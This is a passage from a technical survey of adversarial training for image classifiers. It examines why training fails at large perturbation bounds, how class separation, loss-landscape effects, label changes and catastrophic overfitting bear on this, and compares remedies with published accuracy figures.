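These distances are also only for the closest pair in each dataset. Just above 0.106, the regions around one pair of CIFAR-10 images start to overlap, while nearly all the others remain apart. The sweep continued to 0.15, so its upper end may include some real overlap, but robust accuracy had already dropped by then.

The SVHN figure depends on leaving out three of the 73,257 training images. One picture appears twice with different labels, and another is extremely noisy. No classifier can classify both copies of the duplicate correctly at any bound, but two images in 73,257 can't account for a collapse. More seriously, training recipes often shift and flip the images at random, which creates pairs that Yang and colleagues did not measure. Some of those pairs may be closer than 0.212, though they would have to be much closer to matter at a bound of 0.06.

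### A classifier that fits the attacked images

Yang and colleagues also proved that separation of this kind guarantees a robust classifier. They call data r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Their classifier measures the distance from a picture to each class and picks the nearest one:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\ \operatorname{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all images in class $i$. An attack that moves an image by at most r leaves it within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so the true class is still the nearest (or, at the limit, tied for nearest).

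CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart. At a bound of 0.06, an attacked image is at most 0.06 from its original, so it is at least 0.212 − 0.06 = 0.152 from every training image of another class. By this measure, no attack at that bound can put a training image among the natural images of another class. A rule that gave each image the class of its nearest training image would classify every attacked training image correctly, so nothing in the data forces the training loss to stay high.

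The rule might still do badly on new photographs. A new picture of a dog is far from the training cats, but it may be even further from the training dogs. Yang and colleagues note a related limitation, which is that their theorem concerns all the images a class could contain, while they measured finite datasets. Even if a good classifier exists, a ResNet-18 may not be able to represent it. Yang and colleagues built example networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, but their theorem does not cover network size.

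Poor generalization to new images is a separate problem, and it is already severe at ordinary bounds. When Yang and colleagues ran standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 0.031, the network correctly classified about 93% of training images attacked with PGD-10, but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies the difficulty as finding robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the amount of training data. At large bounds, the network does not fit even its training images.

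### Mixing in the features

The classes are separate in pixel space, so any mixture at the point of failure must be in the network's features, the values that its internal layers compute, as Zhang and colleagues expected. Training can change those features, so the explanation still needs a reason why training does not separate the classes there.

The explanation also holds only if mixing is worse in runs that fail than in runs that succeed. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) measured the spread of each class in feature space and the gaps between classes. The largest spread exceeded the smallest gap for every training method, dataset and architecture it tested. If mixing in this sense is so common, its presence alone can't explain why particular runs collapse. But this comparison uses extremes, so a few stray images are enough to produce the result. The paper also found that a nearest-neighbour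 rule applied to the features lost accuracy whenever the network did. The degree of mixing therefore does track performance, but this correlation doesn't show which causes the other.

### Why training can settle on constant predictions

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied the loss as a function of the weights to find the missing step in the explanation. They found that a larger bound on the perturbation makes this function harder to minimize at both the start and end of training.

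Their simplest illustration has one weight θ, one input $x = 1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$, which falls as θ becomes more negative. With a bound of 0.6, the attacker can move the input anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. The input stays positive, so training can keep lowering the loss by making θ more negative. With a bound of 1.2, the input can be anywhere from −0.2 to 2.2, so the attacker can choose its sign. The attacker can then make $\theta x$ positive for any nonzero θ, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input.

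The same thing happens to a linear classifier with many inputs. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the loss under the worst permitted attack is

$$\ell_\varepsilon(w)=\log\Big(1+e^{-y\,w^{\top}x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\Big)$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The first term in the exponent rewards weights that point towards the correct class. The second is the attacker's gain, and it grows with every weight, useful or not. Liu and colleagues proved, for linear models with three or more classes, that once the bound is large enough the best weights are all zero. The model then gives every image the same scores, and in their words "training completely fails".

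According to the two-class formula, if both classes have equally many images, zero weights are optimal exactly when the average images of the two classes differ by no more than 2ε at every pixel value. Suppose one pixel averages 0.52 in the first class and 0.44 in the second. An attack with ε = 8/255 can darken the first average to 0.489 and brighten the second to 0.471, so the pixel is still brighter on average in the first class. With ε = 0.06, the averages can become 0.46 and 0.50, which reverses their order, and a weight on that pixel does more harm than good.

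This is also a cross-over, but of class averages along the direction the model uses. It can occur while all the individual images remain far apart, because two average photographs can be much more alike than any two of the photographs that went into them. In the linear case, the two explanations therefore describe the same event. The attack moves the classes past each other in the model's scores, so the gradient no longer points towards useful weights.

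The proof does not extend to deep networks, because their loss is not convex and they can use features more complicated than a weighted sum of pixels. But an attacker still cannot change the loss of a network that makes constant predictions. With ten classes, a network that gives every class a probability of 10% always has a loss of 2.30. A network that gives the true class 50% on a natural image but only 5% after the attack has a loss of 3.0 on the attacked image. Although it has learned something, its training loss is higher than that of a network that ignores the image. Networks with random weights usually start close to the constant solution. In ten random draws for CIFAR-10, the average loss under attack at 8/255 was 2.3071.

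Liu and colleagues then measured how quickly real networks leave this starting region by following ResNet-18 networks through the first 2,000 batches of training on CIFAR-10 at different bounds. At larger bounds, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less and the error on attacked training images fell more slowly. Their CIFAR-10 experiments went no higher than 8/255, where training eventually succeeds. The results therefore show that training starts more slowly as the bound grows, but a complete stall at 16/255 is an extrapolation.

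Dead units can also cause constant predictions in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. A unit is dead if it outputs zero for every training image. Attacks cannot affect its output, so adversarial training tends to favour dead units. If every unit in a layer dies, later layers receive the same input for every image and earlier layers receive no gradient, so training cannot recover. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens in narrow networks at large bounds. ResNet-18 has connections that carry signals around each block of layers, so a dead layer is less likely to block the signal completely, but the network's predictions can still become constant. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 on SVHN at 12/255 with a low-compute method that reuses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update, clean and robust accuracy were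 both 18.50% in all five runs, the score for always predicting the most common digit.

Late in training the problem is a different one. The worst perturbation for an image can jump from one place to another after a tiny change in the weights, and the gradient jumps with it. Liu and colleagues bounded the difference between the gradients at two nearby settings of the weights:

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\ \le\ L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

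The constants $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ describe how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. The first term on the right shrinks to zero as the two weight settings approach each other, but the second remains and grows with ε. In the one-weight example, the slope at θ = 0 jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 with a bound of 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 with a bound of 1.2.

The final 2,000 batches of the CIFAR-10 runs fit this account. The gradients had almost vanished by then in training without attacks, but they stayed large under attack, especially at larger bounds, so the weights did not settle. The networks also ended up at sharper minima, where a small step can raise the loss quickly. This makes the last stage of training less precise but doesn't by itself produce a constant classifier, so the slow start is the more likely cause of the failure that Zhang and colleagues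 saw.

### What raising the bound gradually achieves

If the difficulty is leaving the starting region, training could begin with a small bound, where the gradients are large, and increase it once the network has useful features. Liu and colleagues tried increasing the bound linearly and along a cosine curve. For CIFAR-10, both schedules raised the bound from zero to 8/255 over their first half and then kept it there.

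The benefit was small at that bound. Under PGD with 100 steps, ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 45.0% with a constant bound, 46.2% with the cosine schedule and 46.6% with the linear one. The paper's larger gains on CIFAR-10 came from resetting the learning rate and combining the predictions of three networks saved during one run. Together, these two steps raised robust accuracy to 51.1% even with a constant bound, and the schedules then added less than half a percentage point.

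The evidence from MNIST is stronger. Liu and colleagues trained LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, at a bound of 0.4. Under Square Attack, robust accuracy was 80.4% with a constant bound and about 83% with either schedule. PGD with 100 steps gave higher figures, 89.1% and about 91% respectively. Square Attack doesn't use gradients and should not beat PGD, so some gradient masking is likely and the lower figures are more trustworthy. When they narrowed the networks to a quarter and an eighth of the original width, training with a constant bound failed to converge, while both schedules still produced networks with competitive robustness.

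The runs in that comparison used the same images, architecture and final bound, and differed only in whether the bound was constant or scheduled. The narrow networks could evidently represent a robust solution, so the constant-bound runs did not fail for lack of capacity. Overlap in the pixels does not explain their failure either, since the scheduled runs faced the same overlap. At least one pair of regions overlapped, because 2ε is 0.8 at this bound and the closest two MNIST training images of different classes are only 0.737 apart. Overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient for failure, since training failed without it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and succeeded with it on MNIST.

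Raising the learning rate gradually did not have the same effect as raising the bound gradually. Liu and colleagues held the bound at 0.4 and increased the learning rate from zero over the first ten epochs. A low final rate gave a worse result than the rising bound did, and at higher final rates some runs did well while others failed to converge.

Gradually increasing the attack bound also helps narrow down which version of the mixture explanation could be right. By the end of the schedule, the network trains on full-strength attacks that can go well past its decision boundary. If such attacks were harmful at every stage, training should collapse when the bound reaches its final value, but it doesn't. Strong attacks seem to be harmful early in training, when the features are easy to mix. Friendly adversarial training also weakens the attack early on, which may be why it avoided the collapse,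 but it keeps weakening the attack later, when there is less reason to.

### Two PGD-10 recipes

Zhang and colleagues reported that standard adversarial training fails on CIFAR-10 above about 15/255. In the same year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a similar network at 16/255 with the same number of attack steps and got a usable result. Their network had 30.65% robust accuracy when they used early stopping to choose which version to keep. Without early stopping, it had 33.24% robust accuracy and 60.28% clean accuracy.

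| | Zhang and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | PreAct ResNet-18, a variant with its layers in a different order |
| Attack in training | PGD-10 | PGD-10 |
| Attack step size | ε/10 | ε/5 |
| Learning rate | 0.01, cut to 0.001 at epoch 60 | Cyclic, with a peak of 0.3 |
| Length of training | 80 epochs | 30 epochs |
| Test bound | 8/255, with a further PGD test at 16/255 | Same as the training bound |
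| Strongest PGD test | 100 steps | 50 steps with ten restarts |

The test bound can't explain the difference. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a network that withstands every attack at 16/255 on a third of images also withstands every attack at 8/255 on at least a third. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the harder test and still measured robust accuracy well above the 10% expected from guessing.

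The difference in step size probably favors the opposite result as well. With ten steps of ε/10, a pixel value reaches the edge of its range only if every step moves it the same way. One reversal leaves it at 0.8ε. With steps of ε/5, it can reach the edge in five steps, which leaves five to reverse any wrong moves. The larger steps should therefore give a stronger attack on average, and the run that used them succeeded.

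That leaves the learning rate, which peaked thirty times higher in the successful recipe. This might matter because, on the loss-landscape account, the gradients are small, and multiplying them by a small learning rate moves the weights very little. A rate of 0.01 was also low for Zhang and colleagues, who started at 0.1 when they compared stopping rules on the same architecture at 8/255. But other evidence suggests that the learning rate is not the whole explanation. When Shaeiri and colleagues trained at large bounds, changing the learning rate made little difference. Liu and colleagues also found that tuning it did not make adversarial training easier. The recipes also differ in the shape of the learning-rate schedule, the length of training and the order of the layers, any of which could interact with the rate.

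The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues described a sharp drop along a curve, and 16/255 (0.063) is just past that drop. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network trained at 16/255 had a clean accuracy of 60.28%, compared with 81.88% for the one they trained at 8/255. That network could lie on a falling curve without being a constant classifier.

Their results on SVHN go further past the reported limit. Zhang and colleagues saw standard training fail above a bound of about 0.03, or 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 52.08% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 38.32% at 12/255, with clean accuracy of 91.92% and 84.52% respectively. On this dataset they raised the bound from zero over the first 5 of 15 epochs "to prevent convergence to a constant classifier". The loss-landscape account predicts this failure and calls for this remedy, although the learning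 rate and attack step size again differed from those of Zhang and colleagues.

The remedy had limits. Andriushchenko and Flammarion left out their SVHN results above 12/255 because many of the networks were hardly more robust than a constant classifier. The first two SVHN regions also touch at 12/255, but this is probably a coincidence, since contact between the regions around a single pair of training images would barely change the average loss.

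The comparison shows that neither the data nor the bound makes standard training fail at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 or at 12/255 on SVHN. It doesn't show which setting made the difference, because the recipes differ in several. It also doesn't rule out mixing in the features, which neither group measured at these bounds. A better test would start from the recipe of Zhang and colleagues at 16/255, change only the learning rate or only the path to the bound, and record the size of the gradients and the mixing in the features from the first batch. If mixing causes the failure, it should be heavy before the gradients shrink, and the runs that avoid failure should be those in which the mixing clears before that can happen.

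## Training for perturbations large enough to change what people see

Yang and colleagues measured distances between existing photographs, but a picture can look like a deer without matching any deer in the dataset. If an attack makes a picture of a frog look like a deer, adversarial training keeps the label "frog" and penalizes the network for answering "deer", which is what a person would say. Training at large bounds might go badly because some of the labels are wrong.

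### Invariance-based adversarial examples

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied perturbations that change the correct label. They write $O(x)$ for the label a person would give to an image $x$. If a network $f$ classifies $x$ correctly, an invariance-based adversarial example is an altered image $x^*$ with

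$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\neq O(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

An altered image counts only if a person still recognizes some class in it. Tramèr and colleagues use the term "sensitivity-based" for the familiar kind of adversarial example, which changes the network's answer but not a person's.

| | Network still predicts the original class | Network predicts another class |
|---|---|---|
| Person still sees the original class | Correct prediction | Sensitivity-based example: the training label is right |
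| Person sees another class | Invariance-based example: the training label is wrong | The training label is wrong, and the network may be right |

For each image, $\varepsilon^*$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes how a person classifies it. If the training bound is above $\varepsilon^*$, training requires the network to keep its original prediction on an image that people would put in another class. If the bound is below $\varepsilon^*$, the network may remain vulnerable to larger perturbations that people would ignore, such as random noise. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a nearest-neighbour rule that used the measure would always be right.

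Researchers tested how often altering MNIST digits changes the label people give them. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test digit within the bound. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At a bound of 0.3, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

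Adversarial training made networks agree with people less often on these images. Among the successful alterations at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, while a network trained with PGD at that bound agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network whose developers had proved, for 87% of MNIST test digits, that no perturbation within 0.4 could change its correct answer. On the 100 automatic alterations at 0.4, this network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the manual alterations, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is valid, but for images like these it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

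A network can learn this because MNIST digits are almost purely black and white. At a bound of 0.4, a black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white one can fall from 1 to 0.6. A network that only checks whether each pixel is above 0.5 can therefore recover the original digit from any attacked image, even if a person may read the new grey strokes as part of a different digit. Wrong labels therefore do not necessarily stop training, and Liu and colleagues' runs with a rising bound succeeded on MNIST at a bound of 0.4.

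Photographs have no such shortcut. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. They also suggest that the network Shaeiri and colleagues trained to resist perturbations of 32/255 may already be insensitive to changes that matter to people.

### Wrong labels as noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat the problem as one of degree. A perturbation may make a frog look only slightly more like a deer, so that a person would call it a frog with 90% probability instead of 100%. If this happens to every training image, the effect is like giving at least 10% of the training set wrong labels. They proved a lower limit on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$. Leaving out a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows, it is

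$$p_e\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M$$

Here $q$ is the average probability that the assigned label is right for the unaltered image. $L$ caps how fast the true label probabilities change with the input, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of those probabilities. When the perturbation bound ε is small, the limit grows with it. The formula guarantees nothing at larger ε, where the negative term dominates, or when every original image is unambiguous, since $q$ is then 1.

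Their experiment is more informative about large perturbations. They altered a fixed set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using an adversarially trained network, then ran ordinary training on the result. The new network clearly overfitted with perturbations of 16/255, but not with random Gaussian noise, which doesn't push an image towards another class, even at 80/255.

Dong and colleagues use this to explain robust overfitting. The failure at large bounds looks different because the training loss stays high. Wrong labels could still contribute to this failure, but only if they make the training images harder to fit as well as harming generalization.

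### The bound at which labels change

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues designed a training method for this problem in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They divide the images within ε of an original into an "Oracle-Invariant" set, on which a person's (the oracle's) answer stays the same, and an "Oracle-Sensitive" set, on which it changes. Unlike those of Tramèr and colleagues, these definitions do not depend on a network's predictions, so they can describe training images before anyone has trained a network.

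On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues treat every perturbation within 8/255 as label-preserving. At 16/255, some images look partly like another class and others look unchanged. At 32/255, many have changed class, and they see no practical use for robustness at that bound. They therefore aim for a network that resists all attacks at 8/255 and label-preserving attacks at 16/255. On SVHN, where many images have low contrast, they lower these bounds to 4/255 and 12/255.

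Contrast matters because a perturbation bound limits the absolute change in each pixel. Suppose a grey shape has a pixel value of 120 on a background of 136. An attack at 8/255 can lighten the shape and darken the background until both are 128 and the shape disappears. At 16/255, it can make the shape lighter than the background. If the shape is at 60 and the background at 200, an attack at 16/255 still leaves a gap of at least 108. Addepalli and colleagues inspected attacked images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN and found that perturbations that changed the apparent class of low-contrast images left high-contrast ones recognizable.

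Later work casts doubt on 8/255 as a safe limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network to 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. This rule left 727 images invalid, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of these, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong class as the network.

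The study is small, and its labellers were not independent of the research. The attack also targeted an unusually robust network, and attacks on robust networks tend to produce more meaningful changes than attacks on ordinary ones. The study still suggests that some labels are already wrong at the standard bound. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%.

People can also notice a perturbation without changing their answer. In human trials reported by *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants rarely spotted small perturbations but were much better at spotting those of 8/255. The trials show that perturbations of that size are often visible, but not that they change which class people see.

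### Training with partly changed labels

People can't label millions of attacked images during training, so Addepalli and colleagues use different attacks to generate images that change a person's answer and images that don't. They reason that attacks on a robust network tend to make an image look like the class they push it towards. They therefore treat ordinary PGD images at large bounds as the kind that changes a person's answer, and use the network's prediction as a stand-in for that answer.

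For label-preserving images, they would have liked to use Square Attack, whose gradient-free search produces less meaningful patterns, but it is too slow for training. They use PGD with an altered objective instead:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\cdot\text{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the distance between the values that two images produce in a network's intermediate layers. The attack therefore has to fool the classifier while keeping these values close to those of the original image. At λ = 1, the attacked images looked like the originals. At λ = 2, the attack often failed to fool the classifier.

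The usual network for computing LPIPS, an AlexNet trained on natural images, could not separate the two kinds of attack. An adversarially trained network could, so the method uses a weight average (EMA) of the network being trained. The test of this had no human labels. Instead, it used attacks on a robust network as examples of label-changing perturbations and attacks on an ordinary network as examples of label-preserving ones. Separating attacks from these two sources is only indirect evidence that LPIPS can detect when a person's answer changes.

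Images from the label-changing attack get a mixed label:

$$\alpha\, f(x)+(1-\alpha)\, f(x+\hat\delta)$$

Here $f(x)$ gives the network's class probabilities for the natural image, and $\hat\delta$ is a perturbation at the larger bound of 24/255, where any change of class should be clearer. The network trains on the image with $\hat\delta$ clipped to the current bound. Suppose it assigns a natural image of a frog probabilities of 90% for frog and 5% for deer, and with the full $\hat\delta$ added, 20% for frog and 70% for deer. With α = 0.8, the target for the image with the clipped perturbation is 76% frog and 18% deer.

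The bound rises from 4/255 to 16/255 on the schedule described earlier. Below 12/255, the network trains on ordinary PGD images and is trained to give each one the same probabilities as the natural image. Above 12/255, in roughly the last quarter of training, batches alternate between the mixed-label images and the LPIPS images. During this stage, α falls from 1 to 0.8 and λ rises from 0 to 1, so both kinds of image are introduced gradually as label changes become more likely.

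### Accuracy at each bound

The main baseline is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) combined with TRADES. Before each update, AWP shifts the network's weights to raise the loss, which leads to solutions that are less sensitive to small weight changes. Addepalli and colleagues built their method on it. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. GAMA-PGD is a strong gradient-based attack, used here with 100 steps.

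| Test | AWP, trained at 8/255 | AWP, trained at 16/255 | Standard training at 16/255 | Addepalli and colleagues, up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.47 | 71.63 | 64.93 | 80.24 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 49.87 | 40.55 | 46.21 | 50.88 |
| GAMA-PGD, 12/255 | 33.47 | 27.06 | 36.95 | 36.01 |
| Square Attack, 12/255 | 41.05 | 34.42 | 40.53 | 43.20 |
| GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | 19.66 | 15.92 | 26.73 | 22.73 |
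| Square Attack, 16/255 | 28.51 | 24.16 | 32.25 | 31.16 |

Simply raising AWP's training bound to 16/255 made it worse on every test, even those at 16/255. The new method matched the clean accuracy of AWP trained at 8/255 and was one to three points more robust at each bound. These gains are probably not chance, since the standard deviation of robust accuracy under GAMA-PGD was less than 0.2 points over three runs. They don't seem to come from gradient masking either. None of nine attacks at 8/255 brought accuracy below AutoAttack's 50.88%, and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts only lowered it to 55.37%.

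On a Wide ResNet, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 56.17% to 58.04% with no loss of clean accuracy. At 16/255, accuracy under whichever of Square Attack and RayS (another gradient-free attack) was stronger on each image rose from 30.87% to 35.31%. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.91% to 94.61%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 75.72% to 77.96%.

Standard training at 16/255 had the highest robust accuracy at that bound under both attacks, but its clean accuracy was about 15 points lower than the new method's. The network it produced, like Andriushchenko and Flammarion's at the same bound, did not collapse to constant predictions. The new method's main achievement is therefore to avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy.

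Addepalli and colleagues also split the test images into ten groups by contrast. Their method's advantage over AWP grew with contrast. They had hoped for this because attacks on high-contrast images are less likely to change a person's answer, so a model is more clearly right to resist them.

### How much the wrong labels matter

Addepalli and colleagues remove parts of the method one at a time, which lets readers separate the effect of the rising bound from the effect of treating labels differently. "Unmixed" means α = 1, so the target for an attacked image is the network's prediction for the natural image.

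| Version | Clean | GAMA-PGD, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | Square Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound of 16/255, unmixed labels, no LPIPS | 71.64 | 47.59 | 25.91 | 31.75 |
| Rising bound, unmixed labels, no LPIPS | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 | 32.01 |
| Rising bound, mixed labels, no LPIPS | 78.47 | 50.60 | 24.05 | 31.37 |
| Rising bound, unmixed labels, LPIPS | 79.29 | 50.60 | 23.65 | 31.23 |
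| Full method | 80.24 | 51.40 | 22.73 | 31.16 |

The full method has 8.6 points more clean accuracy than the version with a fixed bound. The rising bound alone accounts for 5.5 of those points, and the mixed labels and LPIPS together add the other 3.1. Most of the gain therefore comes without trying to correct the labels. This fits Liu and colleagues' account, in which a large bound makes the early stages of training difficult. It doesn't rule out wrong labels as a cause, because a network with a rising bound also trains for less time on perturbations large enough to change the class.

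The mixed labels and LPIPS lower robust accuracy at 16/255. Under GAMA-PGD the drop may be harmless, because that attack can change how a person would classify the image. The network's changed prediction may then be correct. This doesn't explain the 0.85-point drop under Square Attack, which Addepalli and colleagues chose because it preserves labels. The mixed labels and LPIPS improve clean accuracy and robustness at 8/255, but by this measure they don't improve resistance to label-preserving attacks at 16/255.

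### Misclassified images with correct labels

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, also start from the loss of clean accuracy at large bounds, but they study single-step training and attribute the loss to a different cause: images that the current network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. An attack on such an image further raises the probability of a wrong class. They argue that the network then starts to rely on patterns in the perturbation instead of the object. The training label is correct in these cases, because a person would still see the labeled object, but the network hasn't learned to recognize it yet.

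They sorted each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images into groups by the probability the network gave to the true class. They then changed the perturbation bound for one group at a time and kept it at 8/255 for the rest of the batch.

- With four groups, raising the bound to 16/255 for the least confident images tended to cause catastrophic overfitting. The most confident images tolerated it.
- With 32 groups, lowering the bound to 4/255 for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 by 0.47 and accuracy under C&W at 8/255 by 0.41. Raising the bound to 12/255 for low-confidence groups could trigger catastrophic overfitting, although a group held only four images.

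Lowering the bound raised clean accuracy for every group, as weakening the attack usually does. Robust accuracy under PGD also rose, but only for the least confident group.

Earlier evidence suggests these images are needed despite the trouble they cause. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared attacking only the images the network misclassified with attacking only those it classified correctly. Attacking the misclassified images made training less stable and lowered robust accuracy, but leaving them unattacked gave lower robust accuracy than attacking every image.

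Once catastrophic overfitting has begun, the attack makes the network correctly classify most of the images it would otherwise misclassify. Gui and colleagues call this "label flipping". The term refers to a change in the network's prediction, and the label a person would give the image need not change.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance (DDG), gives each image its own bound:

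$$\xi_i=\xi_{\text{base}}+\kappa\big[\tanh(r_i-\tau_1)-\tanh(\tau_2-r_i)\big]$$

The base bound is 8/255, κ is 2/255, τ₁ is 8 and τ₂ is 120. For the formula to work as intended, the rank $r_i$ must count up from the image classified with the least confidence. Roughly the eight lowest-confidence images in a batch then get a bound near 4/255, the eight highest-confidence images get one near 12/255, and the rest stay at 8/255. Friendly adversarial training also uses weaker attacks on hard images.

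DDG also changes the label when the network misclassifies the attacked image. It adds weight to the true class and subtracts 0.1 (one divided by the number of classes) from the weight of the most probable wrong class. That weight can become negative, and the loss then falls as the network gives the wrong class a lower probability. A penalty on sudden changes in the network's output keeps training stable.

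This label rule does the opposite of the mixed labels used by Addepalli and colleagues. If the model now predicts "deer" for an attacked frog, mixed labels raise the target for "deer" and DDG lowers it. Mixed labels are appropriate if a person would also see a deer, and DDG if the person would still see a frog, but neither method checks what a person would see. Addepalli and colleagues limit the damage from a wrong guess by giving the attacked prediction only a fifth of the weight, while DDG trains mostly at bounds where a person's answer rarely changes. Some low-confidence images may also have such low contrast that a small perturbation can change what people see, in which case a lower bound would help for both reasons.

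A control experiment in the *Supplementary Materials of 'Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training'* (2026) supports using confidence to assign perturbation bounds. Zhao and colleagues assigned the same set of bounds at random, and all three runs ended in catastrophic overfitting. The outcome therefore depends on which images get the large perturbations, not just on how many do.

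The gains in robustness depend heavily on the test attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with DDG had 60.44% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 56.36% for TDAT, the single-step method it modifies. The two had nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack (48.08% and 48.06%) and on clean images (82.67% and 82.46%). Another single-step method, FGSM-PGK, had lower clean accuracy (81.52%) but higher accuracy under AutoAttack (48.94%).

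Zhao and colleagues attribute the small gain to the part of AutoAttack that targets each wrong class in turn, since a defence would have to suppress all of them. Their label rule suppresses only the most probable class. When they removed the rule, accuracy under C&W rose from 49.86% to 50.87% while clean accuracy fell from 82.67% to 80.38%. So the rule trades some robustness for clean accuracy, and accuracy under PGD overstates the result.

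DDG's average training bound also stays at 8/255. The experiments link low-confidence images to instability at that setting, but they don't show that the same images cause the much larger loss of clean accuracy when every image has a bound of 16/255.

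## The 2020 single-step experiment that named catastrophic overfitting

Before 2020, researchers generally considered FGSM training ineffective, because earlier experiments had shown that the robustness it produced could be false. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a large image network, on a mixture of clean and FGSM images from ImageNet. The network correctly classified 88.7% of FGSM test images at 8/255 but only 76.6% of clean ones, even though an attack should lower accuracy.

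They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and it changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so a network can learn to recognize the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label but moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. It also disappeared with multi-step attacks, whose perturbations are more varied. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack does not use true labels, so the leaked label may not fully explain the effect.

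Avoiding the true label did not make the network robust either. After training on the least-likely-class attack, the network had 74.5% accuracy under that attack at 8/255, but only 3.0% under the multi-step version, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

### How training can weaken its own attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained this result with the min-max objective. Single-step training minimizes the loss on the FGSM image, and a flexible enough network can make that loss small in two ways:

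$$\ell(x_{\text{FGSM}})\approx\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\approx 0\qquad\text{or}\qquad \ell(x_{\text{FGSM}})\ll\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)$$

On the left, the network resists every permitted perturbation. On the right, harmful perturbations exist, but the loss is so curved near the image that one gradient step doesn't find them. The training loss is equally low in both cases. Tramèr and colleagues call the solution on the right a degenerate minimum.

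They found signs of it in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on the least-likely-class attack. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached on an undefended network, but only 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the undefended network's, but they pointed in directions unhelpful to the attack.

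Tramèr and colleagues exposed the problem by adding a random step before the gradient step. They moved every pixel value up or down at random by half the bound, then used the other half for the gradient step. The table gives error rates in per cent on 10,000 ImageNet test images at a bound of 16/256.

| Attack | Undefended Inception v3 | Inception v3 after single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
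| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

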